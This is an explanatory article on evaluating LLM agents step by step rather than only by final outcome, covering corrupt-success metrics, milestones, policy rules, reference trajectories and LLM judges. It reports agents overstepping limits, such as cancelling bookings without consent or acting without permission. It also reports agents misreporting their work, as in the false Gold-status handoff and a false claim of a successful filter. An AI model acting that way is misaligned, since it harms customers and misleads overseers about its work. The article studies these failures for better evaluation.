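# Step-level evaluation of LLM agents

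## What a final success score leaves out

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by taking actions through tools and reading the results. These actions may be database queries, web clicks, shell commands or messages to a customer. Step-level evaluation grades each action, while most benchmarks grade only how the task ended. Here, a step is one message or tool call by the agent. The trajectory is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to the environment.

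Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write a trajectory as a chain of triples (A, E, O), where A is the agent's action, E is the state of the environment, and O is the observation that comes back. The agent chooses each action from the state and observation just before it. A fixed update rule then combines the old state, the old observation and the new action into the new state. Since the state includes the whole conversation log as well as the database, a mistake at turn 3 becomes part of the input at every later turn. This makes steps harder to grade than separate answers.

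### A run that passes

The following run is invented, and later sections score it again by other methods. A customer asks a travel company's agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare. Company policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it cancels anything, and the opening request does not count as confirmation. The agent does this:

1. It looks up the customer.
2. It looks up the booking.
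3. It searches for other flights, which nobody asked for.
4. It cancels the booking without asking for confirmation.
5. It requests the refund. The payment service replies that it is down and has paid nothing.
6. It sends the request again, and the refund goes through.
7. It checks that the refund exists.
8. It tells the customer that it has finished.

An automatic grader that checks the database afterwards finds a cancelled booking and one refund. This is the correct final state, so the run passes.

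Most benchmarks score end-to-end success in roughly this way, using a check suited to the task's output. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, runs unit tests on the agent's code. τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, compares the final database with the expected one. GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, compares a short answer with a stored answer. These checks need few resources, give repeatable results, and leave the agent free to take any route. They also don't rely on the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight when the database may hold no reservation. If the agent above had stopped after step 5 and claimed success, a database check would have caught the false claim.

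### The gap, in 2025 and in 2026

*Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, March 2025) states that many benchmarks rely on "coarse-grained, end-to-end success metrics". These measure overall performance but do little to diagnose a particular failure, because they don't show intermediate decisions such as the choice of tool or the quality of the reasoning. The survey calls for standardized, fine-grained metrics that capture the agent's trajectory. Its early examples include WebCanvas, a web benchmark that measures how many key pages an agent reaches along the way, and the commercial platforms LangSmith and Galileo.

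Sixteen months later Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, kept that passage almost unchanged, minus the examples, but they revised their review of the platforms that developers use to test agents. In 2025 they had credited step-by-step grading with helping to find the root causes of errors. In 2026 they were more guarded, observing that a common approach grades each step in isolation and overlooks how steps depend on one another. Developers can compare two versions of an agent and see which did better, but attributing the difference causally to specific steps or decisions "is not yet possible".

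Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than the problem they named in 2025. A platform can score step 3 without showing whether that step caused the task to fail. Their remark is about the platforms, though, and researchers have been working on ways to find the step responsible.

Fine-grained scoring appears to be rare. Oh and colleagues sorted 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 by when the scoring happens. Thirty (68%) score a run once, at the end of the trajectory. Ten (23%) score milestones, which are intermediate conditions that a run should reach, and four (9%) score every turn. They describe their list as non-exhaustive, so the percentages are a rough guide to the field.

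Even four may be too high a count, because one of them, Mind2Web, compares the action an agent predicts with a recorded action on saved web pages. Yehudai and colleagues point out that a wrong action in a static environment like this doesn't affect later steps. Mind2Web scores every turn, but those turns don't form a run that the agent carried out itself.

Oh and colleagues attribute the shortage to the money and time that labeling takes. Runs can exceed a hundred steps, and many researchers can't afford to have a frontier model label runs that long. A human annotator may need a couple of hours just to understand the policies that govern a task.

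### Corrupt success

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, tried to find out how many passes resemble the invented run. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, describes a run on four axes. Utility is whether the run succeeded by the benchmark's criteria. Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and redundant tool calls. Interaction quality covers how the agent treated the user, and procedural integrity covers whether it followed the rules and told the truth about what it had seen and done.

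They then define a corrupt success as a run that passes the benchmark but fails at least one of six yes-or-no tests:

- The agent's actions comply with policy.
- Its statements about policy match the actual policy.
- Its claims about what it did match its tool calls.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
- It respects the user's explicit preferences.
- It answers each direct question or explains why it cannot.

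The stricter score is U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆, where U is the benchmark's verdict and I₁ to I₆ are the results of the six tests. Each value is 0 or 1, so failing any one test turns a pass into a fail. The invented run has U = 1, but step 4 broke policy, so U′ = 0. The pointless flight search at step 3 doesn't affect U′ because none of the six tests measures efficiency.

Cao and colleagues applied this to τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, running each of three models four times per task. A language model acting as a judge read the policy, the task's expected solution and the full transcript, and marked the violations.

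| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate with the six tests | Share of passes reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt. The stricter score also changed the order of the models: Mistral scored higher than Kimi on retail tasks under the ordinary score but lower under the stricter one. Consistency fell even more. No model had four clean successes in four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks in either domain.

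In one of the airline cases, the agent passed even though it gave a human colleague false information. A customer with a regular membership insisted that they had Gold status and wanted compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the profile, which listed the membership as regular, but then handed the case to the colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, and it did both.

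The percentages come from a GPT-5 judge, and GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms look uncommon there. However, reading flagged runs cannot reveal violations that the judge missed, and they only spot-checked the retail runs.

A bigger uncertainty is what should count as a violation. The six tests treat every breach as disqualifying, whatever its severity, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One of the forbidden patterns was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the customer. This pattern occurred in 128 of 140 Claude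 runs, often enough to produce a high violation rate on its own.

For that reason, the most reliable figure is probably a lower one. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, which involves getting care for a patient from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Each case is based on a real one, and expert advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions. A program checks each action as the agent takes it, to verify that the agent has permission and has evidence for what it asserts. An LLM translates the agent's plain-language requests into operations but plays no part in the grading.

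Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a procedural rule along the way. In 164 of these, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, and did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs. These results cover one domain, but the models are recent and the rules, such as asking for consent before sharing medical records, matter to patients. AgenTest, which the next section covers, also found bugs that don't show in the final state.

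### A wrong criterion and an unexplained failure

Corrupt success shows that the pass criterion left out a requirement. The remedy is to add that requirement, so none of this is yet a reason to grade every step.

Sometimes the finished product is enough to show what the criterion missed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the maintainers would turn away roughly half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency: they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. Their objections ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or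 did not fix the issue. They could see all of it in the final code, and a record of the agent's steps would have added nothing to the verdict. (The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as human contributors usually do, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do.)

The final database doesn't show that the confirmation was missing in the invented run, so a grader has to search the trajectory for a confirmation before the cancellation. But this adds only one condition on the whole run. Nobody needs to grade the other seven steps, and the result is still a single pass or fail, as in BABA-Bench.

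A criterion can also fail a good run. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. AgentRewardBench, a study of automatic judges for web agents discussed later, found that rule-based checks undercount success. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes how to review a run that met every subgoal but still received a fail. The reviewer checks whether the completed state persisted and whether the agent gave the required final response. These checks distinguish a grader's mistake from a run in which the agent finished the work and then spoiled it before stopping.

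Even when the criterion is right and the run did fail, the score is of little use to whoever has to improve the agent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to find a message from a colleague and react to it with a fire emoji. An agent that never finds the message scores zero, and so does one that finds it but applies the wrong emoji.

Chung and colleagues built ten websites to tell such cases apart at scale. The sites' software records every meaningful change of state, and success is split into two parts. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before committing to an action was the right one. Execution is the success rate among the runs where exploration succeeded. The overall rate is approximately the product of the two, so different pairs can give nearly the same overall rate. GUI-Owl, a small web agent, found the right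 item in 43.3% of its runs and completed 78.6% of those. UI-TARS, a similar-sized competitor, found it in 49.2% and completed 73.9% of those. Their overall rates were 34.4% and 37.1%. The gaps are only a few points wide, but they suggest improving exploration in GUI-Owl and execution in UI-TARS, which can't be inferred from the overall rates alone.

Partial credit recovers some of this information. The WebArena-Lite audit divides each task into subgoals and computes progress P(t) after every step t as the fraction of subgoals met. With two subgoals, a cancelled booking and a paid refund, the agent in the invented run would end at P = 1/2 if it gave up at step 5, while an agent that never found the customer would end at 0. But an agent that cancelled the booking and forgot the refund would also end at 1/2. It never met the outage, so teaching it to retry a failed payment would not help. Only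 the steps after the cancellation distinguish these two failures.

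## Checking steps against written requirements

A program can distinguish the agent that ran into the outage from the agent that forgot the refund if the log records the tool called at each step, the arguments, the result and any change in the environment. Steps 5 and 6 of the invented run are the same call with the same arguments and differ only in their results. A log of calls alone would show two refund requests, which in another run might mean that the agent paid the customer twice.

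*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a guide for developers, recommends a separate test for each of these parts. In its example, which is also a cancellation, code can check that the agent chose the cancellation tool, passed the right order number, got a successful response, and changed the order's status before telling the customer it was cancelled. Step 4 of the invented run would pass all these checks. The guide warns that a valid call can still be wrong if the user did not approve it, so approval needs its own check.

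### Milestones

An agent may reach a milestone by any route. Evaluations usually report the share of milestones reached, which the WebArena-Lite audit computes after every step.

*AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for multi-turn agents, introduced a "progress rate" of this kind to capture improvements too small to change the success rate. TheAgentCompany (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, gives partial credit at checkpoints within each task. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the progress rate is the average progress over all tasks, and an LLM judges whether the agent met each subgoal.

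Suppose the invented run has five milestones: customer identified, booking found, consent given, booking cancelled and refund paid. Progress is 1/5 after step 1 and 2/5 after step 2. It stays at 2/5 during the pointless flight search, rises to 3/5 with the cancellation, stays there during the outage and ends at 4/5 with the refund. This agent missed only consent, but one that missed only the refund would get the same score, so it is better to report each milestone separately.

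In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that hunt for bugs. Each of their 200 tasks gives an agent a working web application with a real bug and names only the area to search. The agent has to find the bug by using the application, then repair it. They divided each run into five stages, where an agent reaches a stage only after reaching all the earlier ones, and averaged the results over 14 agents. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

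| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the feature that contains the bug | 75.4% | – |
| Identifies the faulty behavior | 50.0% | 66% |
| Diagnoses the cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Fixes the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Keeps nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

Nearly all failed runs fail before the agent diagnoses the fault. A quarter of the runs never reach the right feature, and a third of the rest reach it without identifying the fault. Agents sometimes miss a fault even when it is visible. In Focalboard, a project-board application, a board that one user shares never appears in the other user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents that all reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed the fault, GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behavior was intended because the existing unit tests expected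 no change to the sidebar.

An LLM judged the first three stages by reading each trajectory alongside a description of the real bug. Judgments for the last two came from browser tests run by another agent. A separate experiment that didn't rely on the stage judgments supports the diagnosis. When Yao and colleagues told five of the agents what the bug was, the agents' pass rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to about 96%.

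### Rules on order and permission

The invented run is missing the consent milestone, but a run would pass an unordered list of milestones even if the customer consented only after the cancellation. A rule can include the order the policy requires by stating that, before any cancellation, the agent must have asked the customer to confirm it and the customer must have agreed. Checking the invented run against this rule shows that the agent cancelled without consent at step 4.

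Code can prove this breach because the agent sent the customer no message before it cancelled. If they had exchanged messages, a program could confirm that the exchange came before the cancellation, but it might not be able to determine whether "I suppose so, what would I get back?" counts as agreement.

Somebody has to write such rules, and a company's policy document rarely contains them all. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, used LLMs to collect them for the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench. They drew on three sources:

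- Tool definitions supplied argument formats and dependencies between calls.
- The agent's instructions supplied explicit business rules, each with a supporting quotation.
- The LLM's general knowledge supplied rules that nobody had written down, such as that only the owner of a reservation may have it changed.

After merging duplicates and discarding rules that the agent's environment gave no way to test, they had 369 rules.

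They then split each rule into cases and wrote each case in Given-When-Then form, a template from software testing. "Given" states the conditions, "When" the request or event, and "Then" what the agent must, may or must not do. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if insurance covers the reason. This rule gives four cases in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not. In both of those two, the first three conditions fail, and the customer either has no insurance or has insurance that doesn't cover the reason. Splitting the rules this way produced 551 specifications. Human annotators judged 88.0% of them correct, including all of those from tool definitions but only 80.6% of those from general knowledge.

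To test a specification, AgenTest sets up a database that satisfies the Given part and has a simulated customer make the request. It could do this for 504 of the 551 specifications. With a straightforward customer, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated only 6 specifications. Quan and colleagues therefore added two rounds with more difficult customers, who might give consent before hearing the details or ask to change somebody else's booking. Over all three rounds, the DeepSeek agents violated 89 specifications and agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash violated 121. These totals count specifications violated at least once under pressure, so they are not failure rates for ordinary service. Only 7.7% of the DeepSeek runs exposed a violation of the specification being tested.

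Among the runs with a violation, 60% of DeepSeek's and 59% of Qwen's ended in a state that did not reveal it. Some of these runs left the database unchanged, and others produced a state that a compliant run could also produce, as in the invented run. Quan and colleagues also left out the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which contributed many of the violations in *Willful Disobedience*, so it does not inflate their totals.

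About half of the DeepSeek violations (45 of 89) broke rules that neither the instructions nor the tool definitions stated. Quan and colleagues accept that an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it never received, but they treat these violations as defects of the whole system, which a developer may have to fix in the tools. A team comparing models should probably count them separately.

AgenTest relies only partly on code. In the tests with a straightforward customer, 492 of the 579 checks (85%) were fixed rules about calls and database states, but LLMs had extracted those rules. An LLM also decided the conversational checks, including whether the customer had confirmed. It had to support each decision with a quotation from the trajectory, and code verified that the quotation was there. The combined checker reported 195 violations in the DeepSeek runs, and reviewers confirmed 161 of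 them (82.6%). Two researchers reviewed every run by hand, so the totals of 89 and 121 don't depend on the checker's accuracy.

### Comparing a run with a reference trajectory

A rule covers one requirement. A reference trajectory lists all the actions that the evaluator expects, and software compares the run with the list. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines the common measures:

- Exact match is 1 if the run has the same actions in the same order and no others, and otherwise 0.
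- In-order match is 1 if the run has every expected action in the expected order. Extra actions are allowed.
- Any-order match, or unordered matching, is 1 if the run has every expected action in any order. Extra actions are again allowed.
- Precision is the share of the run's actions that appear in the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference's actions that appear in the run.

The invented run could be checked against five expected actions: look up the customer, look up the booking, ask for confirmation, cancel, and refund. The agent took seven actions, not counting the final report. Four match the expected actions, if the failed refund request counts as an extra. The table compares the run with two variants in which the agent does ask for confirmation.

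| Measure | Never asks | Asks before cancelling | Asks after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Precision | 4/7 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

Exact match rejects all three runs, including the acceptable one, because of the extra actions. Precision and recall can't distinguish asking before the cancellation from asking after it. Only in-order matching separates the acceptable run from the other two, but it would also accept an agent that asked, was told "no" and cancelled anyway.

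The result also depends on what the software counts as an action. Google Cloud compares only tool calls, so it leaves out asking the customer for confirmation, which is a message. The reference then has four calls, and the original run makes all of them in the right order, so it gets an in-order match of 1 and a recall of 4/4. Its precision is 5/7 by Google Cloud's formula, because both refund requests count as appearing in the reference. The comparison no longer detects the one serious fault in the run.

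Reference trajectories work best when the path itself is a requirement. *Evaluation Criteria*, a page in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends matching an agent's steps against a reference trajectory for fixed workflows, for tasks where a small deviation changes the outcome, and for checking that an update has not altered established behavior. ADK uses exact matching by default, but the page suggests any-order matching for a batch of searches on one subject.

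*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons on 5,670 requests, using 1,228 working tools for travel, finance and other domains. Some requests need several independent calls, while others need a chain in which each call uses the previous call's output. The benchmark measures whether the model chose exactly the expected tools, what share of them it included, and whether the arguments were right. It does not score dependency order separately, so order affects only the exact-match score on chains.

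Several measures together help locate the weakness. On indirectly worded requests for independent calls, Claude 3.7 included 55.4% of the expected tools on average but chose exactly the right set only 13.5% of the time. Dependencies between calls made less difference than wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched exactly on 85.1% of plainly worded requests for independent calls, 80.7% of chains and 44.2% of the indirectly worded requests.

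These models are from 2025, and *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that the benchmark mainly tests one-shot prediction. The model lists its calls without seeing any results, so most of the scores measure the quality of a plan and don't reflect whether the model can recover from a failed call.

### When several paths are valid

Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and such a check would mark these as failures. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks and prefers outcome-based checks.

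TRAJECT-Bench offers some evidence for this, although He and colleagues removed duplicate tools so that each request would have one right choice. On the indirectly worded requests, GPT-5 mini chose exactly the expected tools 15.5% of the time but reached the right final answer 38.0% of the time. So on at least 22.5% of these requests, its answer was marked right but exact matching would fail it for choosing different tools. Not all of these are valid alternative paths, because a model sometimes knows the answer without any tool and the LLM that marked the answers can make mistakes. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* goes further by building the reference into the environment. Any call outside the reference returns a failure message, so an agent on another valid path cannot continue.

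The objection is convincing against requiring an exact sequence of steps, but much weaker against checking an agent's steps in general. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message, alongside checks on the final state. AgenTest's hidden violations are another reason to keep such step checks.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for alternatives by fixing only the order that matters. It arranges milestones in a graph, where each can count as reached only after the milestones it depends on. In the invented task, cancellation would require the booking and the confirmation, and the refund would require the cancellation, but the agent could look up the customer and the booking in either order. To build the graph, an LLM drafts several plans for the task, code rejects plans with nonexistent tools or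 circular orders, and the milestones that most of the remaining plans share are kept. This last step is a weakness because a valid run may be able to skip a milestone that most plans include.

An evaluator can also write several references and take the best match. This suits tasks with two or three distinct routes, such as a refund to a card or a voucher. It works poorly for steps that can happen in any order, because five independent searches have 120 possible orders. A single unordered group would cover them all. Yehudai and colleagues add that writing references by hand is often infeasible.

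The safest course is to require only what every acceptable run must satisfy. AgenTest applies this principle to dependencies between tools. For example, the cancellation tool needs a reservation number, which can come from either the lookup tool or the customer. An LLM therefore removes the rule that a lookup must come before a cancellation.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) takes the same approach to agents that answer questions from company records. A human-reviewed contract specifies which records the agent may use, up to what date, and where it must search before claiming that something doesn't exist. The agent may otherwise take any steps, and code checks the log against the contract. An agent that searches only the ticket system and then reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident fails the search requirement, even if no review exists. In one case, two LLM judges gave a plausible answer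 0.85 or more, but GroundEval scored it 0 because the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended.

Incorrect rules and milestones can still penalize valid runs. Of AgenTest's 66 incorrect specifications, 19 contradicted the agent's instructions or tool documentation. One forbade duplicate items in an exchange, although the exchange tool explicitly allows them. SWEeper-Bench's stages may also be too strict. The 15 agents' published pass rates average at least 46.9% whichever agent is left out, but only 40.8% of runs reached all five stages. If both figures describe the same runs, about 6% of runs repaired the bug without credit for at least one earlier stage. Either those agents fixed a fault they had not identified, or the LLM missed evidence that they had identified it.

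In the invented task, every acceptable run has to meet only three requirements: the customer agrees to the cancellation, the agent then cancels the right booking, and the customer receives one refund. None of them covers the flight search at step 3. The customer didn't ask for that search, but a rule against unrequested searches would also penalize an agent for offering an alternative flight to a customer who might have welcomed it.

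## Judging steps that no rule covers

It takes judgment to decide whether the flight search at step 3 helped. Matching against a reference trajectory would mark it wrong. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) compared labels from this kind of matching to an LLM judge's labels on two sets of recorded web and phone tasks. The two agreed on 74% to 82% of steps, and in most disagreements the step failed the match but the judge considered it productive. This doesn't show that the judge was right. To find out, a team has to define its labels, have people apply them to a sample of steps, and compare the judge's labels with theirs.

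### Writing a labelling guide

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, did this for 1,000 trajectories. They took 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents look for information, BFCL, where they call functions, and τ²-bench. Five models attempted every task, and people labelled all 8,509 steps. A step here is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it. There are three labels:

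- +1 means correct and useful, such as a right tool call or the correction of an earlier mistake.
- 0 means neutral or exploratory. The step was reasonable but made little difference, or it failed for an outside reason such as a dead web page.
- -1 means wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool result, breaking policy, inventing evidence, or repeating a failed action without changing approach.

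The neutral label is there because agents often have to try things to learn how an environment works. The flight search gets a 0.

These short definitions leave many cases open, but Fan and colleagues' instructions for LLM judges settle some of them. The judge must assess each step on what the agent knew at the time and ignore the outcome. A false statement can get a 0 if nothing later relies on it. The instructions also allow the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, which *Willful Disobedience* counted as a violation.

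Step 6 of the invented run shows why a guide needs this much detail. The agent repeated a failed request unchanged, which normally earns a -1. But the payment service was temporarily down and had paid nothing, so one retry was sensible. A team that expects outages should write this exception into its guide in advance, so that annotators label steps like this one the same way.

The guide also needs a rule for what happens after a mistake. AgentProcessBench uses error propagation: after a -1, every later step that depends on the error also gets a -1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unaffected by it. This keeps an agent from earning credit for work built on a mistake. It changes the labels of the invented run considerably:

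| Step | With propagation | Without propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the customer | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Looks up the booking | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Searches for other flights | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Cancels without confirmation | -1 | -1 |
| 5. Requests the refund during the outage | -1 | 0 |
| 6. Requests it again and succeeds | -1 | +1 |
| 7. Checks the refund | -1 | +1 |
| 8. Reports that it has finished | -1 | +1 |
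| Correct steps | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

When an agent cancels a booking without permission and then successfully issues the refund, the refund counts as wrong if the evaluator carries earlier errors forward to later steps, and as correct if not. Both readings are defensible, so the share of correct steps is hard to interpret unless evaluators also report which rule they used.

Even then, a weak agent can score high on this measure. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in AgentProcessBench but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more errors. In the invented run, an agent that gave up after step 2 would have a perfect share despite having done nothing for the customer.

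### Measuring agreement between people

Two people labelled each AgentProcessBench trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They then settled the rest by discussion. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since a few labels account for most steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement.

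After pilot studies showed that people found the harder tasks ambiguous, Fan and colleagues gave the annotators the official solutions and labels from three LLMs, and told them to verify every step themselves. Annotators who see the same suggestions may agree because they both follow them. To check for this anchoring, a separate group relabelled 100 of the trajectories without the LLM labels. Their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps.

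Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. That is plausible, because the final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. But some anchoring could equally explain the five-point drop, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For evaluating an LLM judge, 84% is probably the fairer human benchmark, because it measures how well people do without suggestions.

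Asking narrower questions may help people agree. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,264 labels on agents that operate a desktop computer. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. Kappa between independent annotators ranged from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the targeted subgoal. But annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and the whole project took over 5,000 hours.

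### Testing an LLM judge

At that price, most teams will want an LLM to do the labelling. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which uses an LLM to check agents' runs against written constraints, does this in a sensible order. Two people first label a sample chosen by a preset plan, to see whether the guide gives consistent results. The LLM then labels the same sample. The researchers compare its labels with the human ones before they freeze the prompt and run it on everything else. A team that has rewritten its prompt to fit the sample needs fresh runs for the final comparison.

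Low agreement between a person and a model is hard to interpret if agreement between people hasn't been measured. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and one model sorted 56 steps by the kind of behavior they contained. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.11 for grounding. Because only one person annotated the steps, we can't tell whether the model misapplied the categories or the categories were too vague for anyone to apply.

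AgentProcessBench scores judges with two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge's labels and the human labels have their first -1 at the same step, or in which neither contains a -1.

Suppose the human labels for the invented run use propagation, but a judge ignores it and gives the labels in the right-hand column of the table above. The judge matches the human labels only on steps 1 to 4, so its step accuracy is 50%, even though it finds the first error. Another judge might approve the cancellation and mark everything from step 5 onward as wrong. That judge would miss the agent's only mistake but have a step accuracy of 87.5%.

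The best of the 20 judges that Fan and colleagues tested was Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, at 81.6% step accuracy and 65.8% first-error accuracy. The 81.6% is close to the 84% that people managed without suggestions. It is less impressive beside a judge that labels every step +1, which would score roughly 63%, going by the published shares of each label. Eight of the 20 judges did worse than that. First errors were harder to find, and the best judge misplaced them in a third of the trajectories. (The first error need not be the decisive error, which the next section covers.)

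The best proprietary judge and the best open one both used +1 too often and had trouble with neutral steps, which they most often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of an exploratory step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what it found. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge can get nearly all of them wrong and still have high step accuracy. A team that wants to find wasted effort should check accuracy on each label separately. On the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

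The newest of these judges date from around the start of 2026, and some are from 2024. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports later results on the same benchmark. The team trained small models to label steps, rewarding them only for correct verdicts on the whole run. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the score for finding errors in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2, but raised first-error accuracy on agents only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Their analysis suggests the gains differ because the method works best when the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome, as in mathematics. An agent run can pass despite a serious error, as the invented run does.

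OSWorld-Pro reports results for a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight even when one is rare.

| Question about the step | People | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
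| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge nearly matched people at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but was far behind them at judging whether a step helped. It was also too optimistic, like the older judges. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, it did so in 9.7%, so reasoning made this bias worse.

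A team can also look for a judge's biases by deliberately damaging good runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this for judges that compare two trajectories. It pads a run with useless steps to test whether the judge prefers longer runs, and inserts a call to a nonexistent tool to test whether the judge detects the invalid call. For the travel agent, a team could delete the confirmation from a compliant run and check whether the verdict changes.

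### How much of the run to judge at once

The simplest judge reads the whole run and gives one verdict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 web trajectories. Experts had recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent kept repeating itself. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Official rule-based checks were more precise (83.8%) but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent replied in a full sentence.

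The judges often accepted the agent's claims about its own work. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. This is a reason to give a judge the tool results, and perhaps to leave out the agent's commentary on them.

Newer judges err in the other direction, by failing to recognize successful runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested LLM judges, including GPT-5.6, on the same benchmark. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but they recognized only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Side effects, the category closest to the unauthorized cancellation, remained difficult. In that category, models built to give a verdict without reasoning had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 6.5% and 35.3%.

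A whole-run verdict also doesn't locate the error, and asking for locations in the same pass works badly on long runs. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, each in a specific span (one model call or one tool call). *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compared a single pass over the whole trace with a system that judges each span separately and adds a few checks on the whole run. Both methods used GPT-5.4.

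| Share of flagged errors | Single pass | Span by span |
|---|---|---|
| Right span, GAIA | 29.2% | 82.3% |
| Right span, SWE-bench | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Right span and right type, GAIA | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| Right span and right type, SWE-bench | 1.4% | 63.8% |

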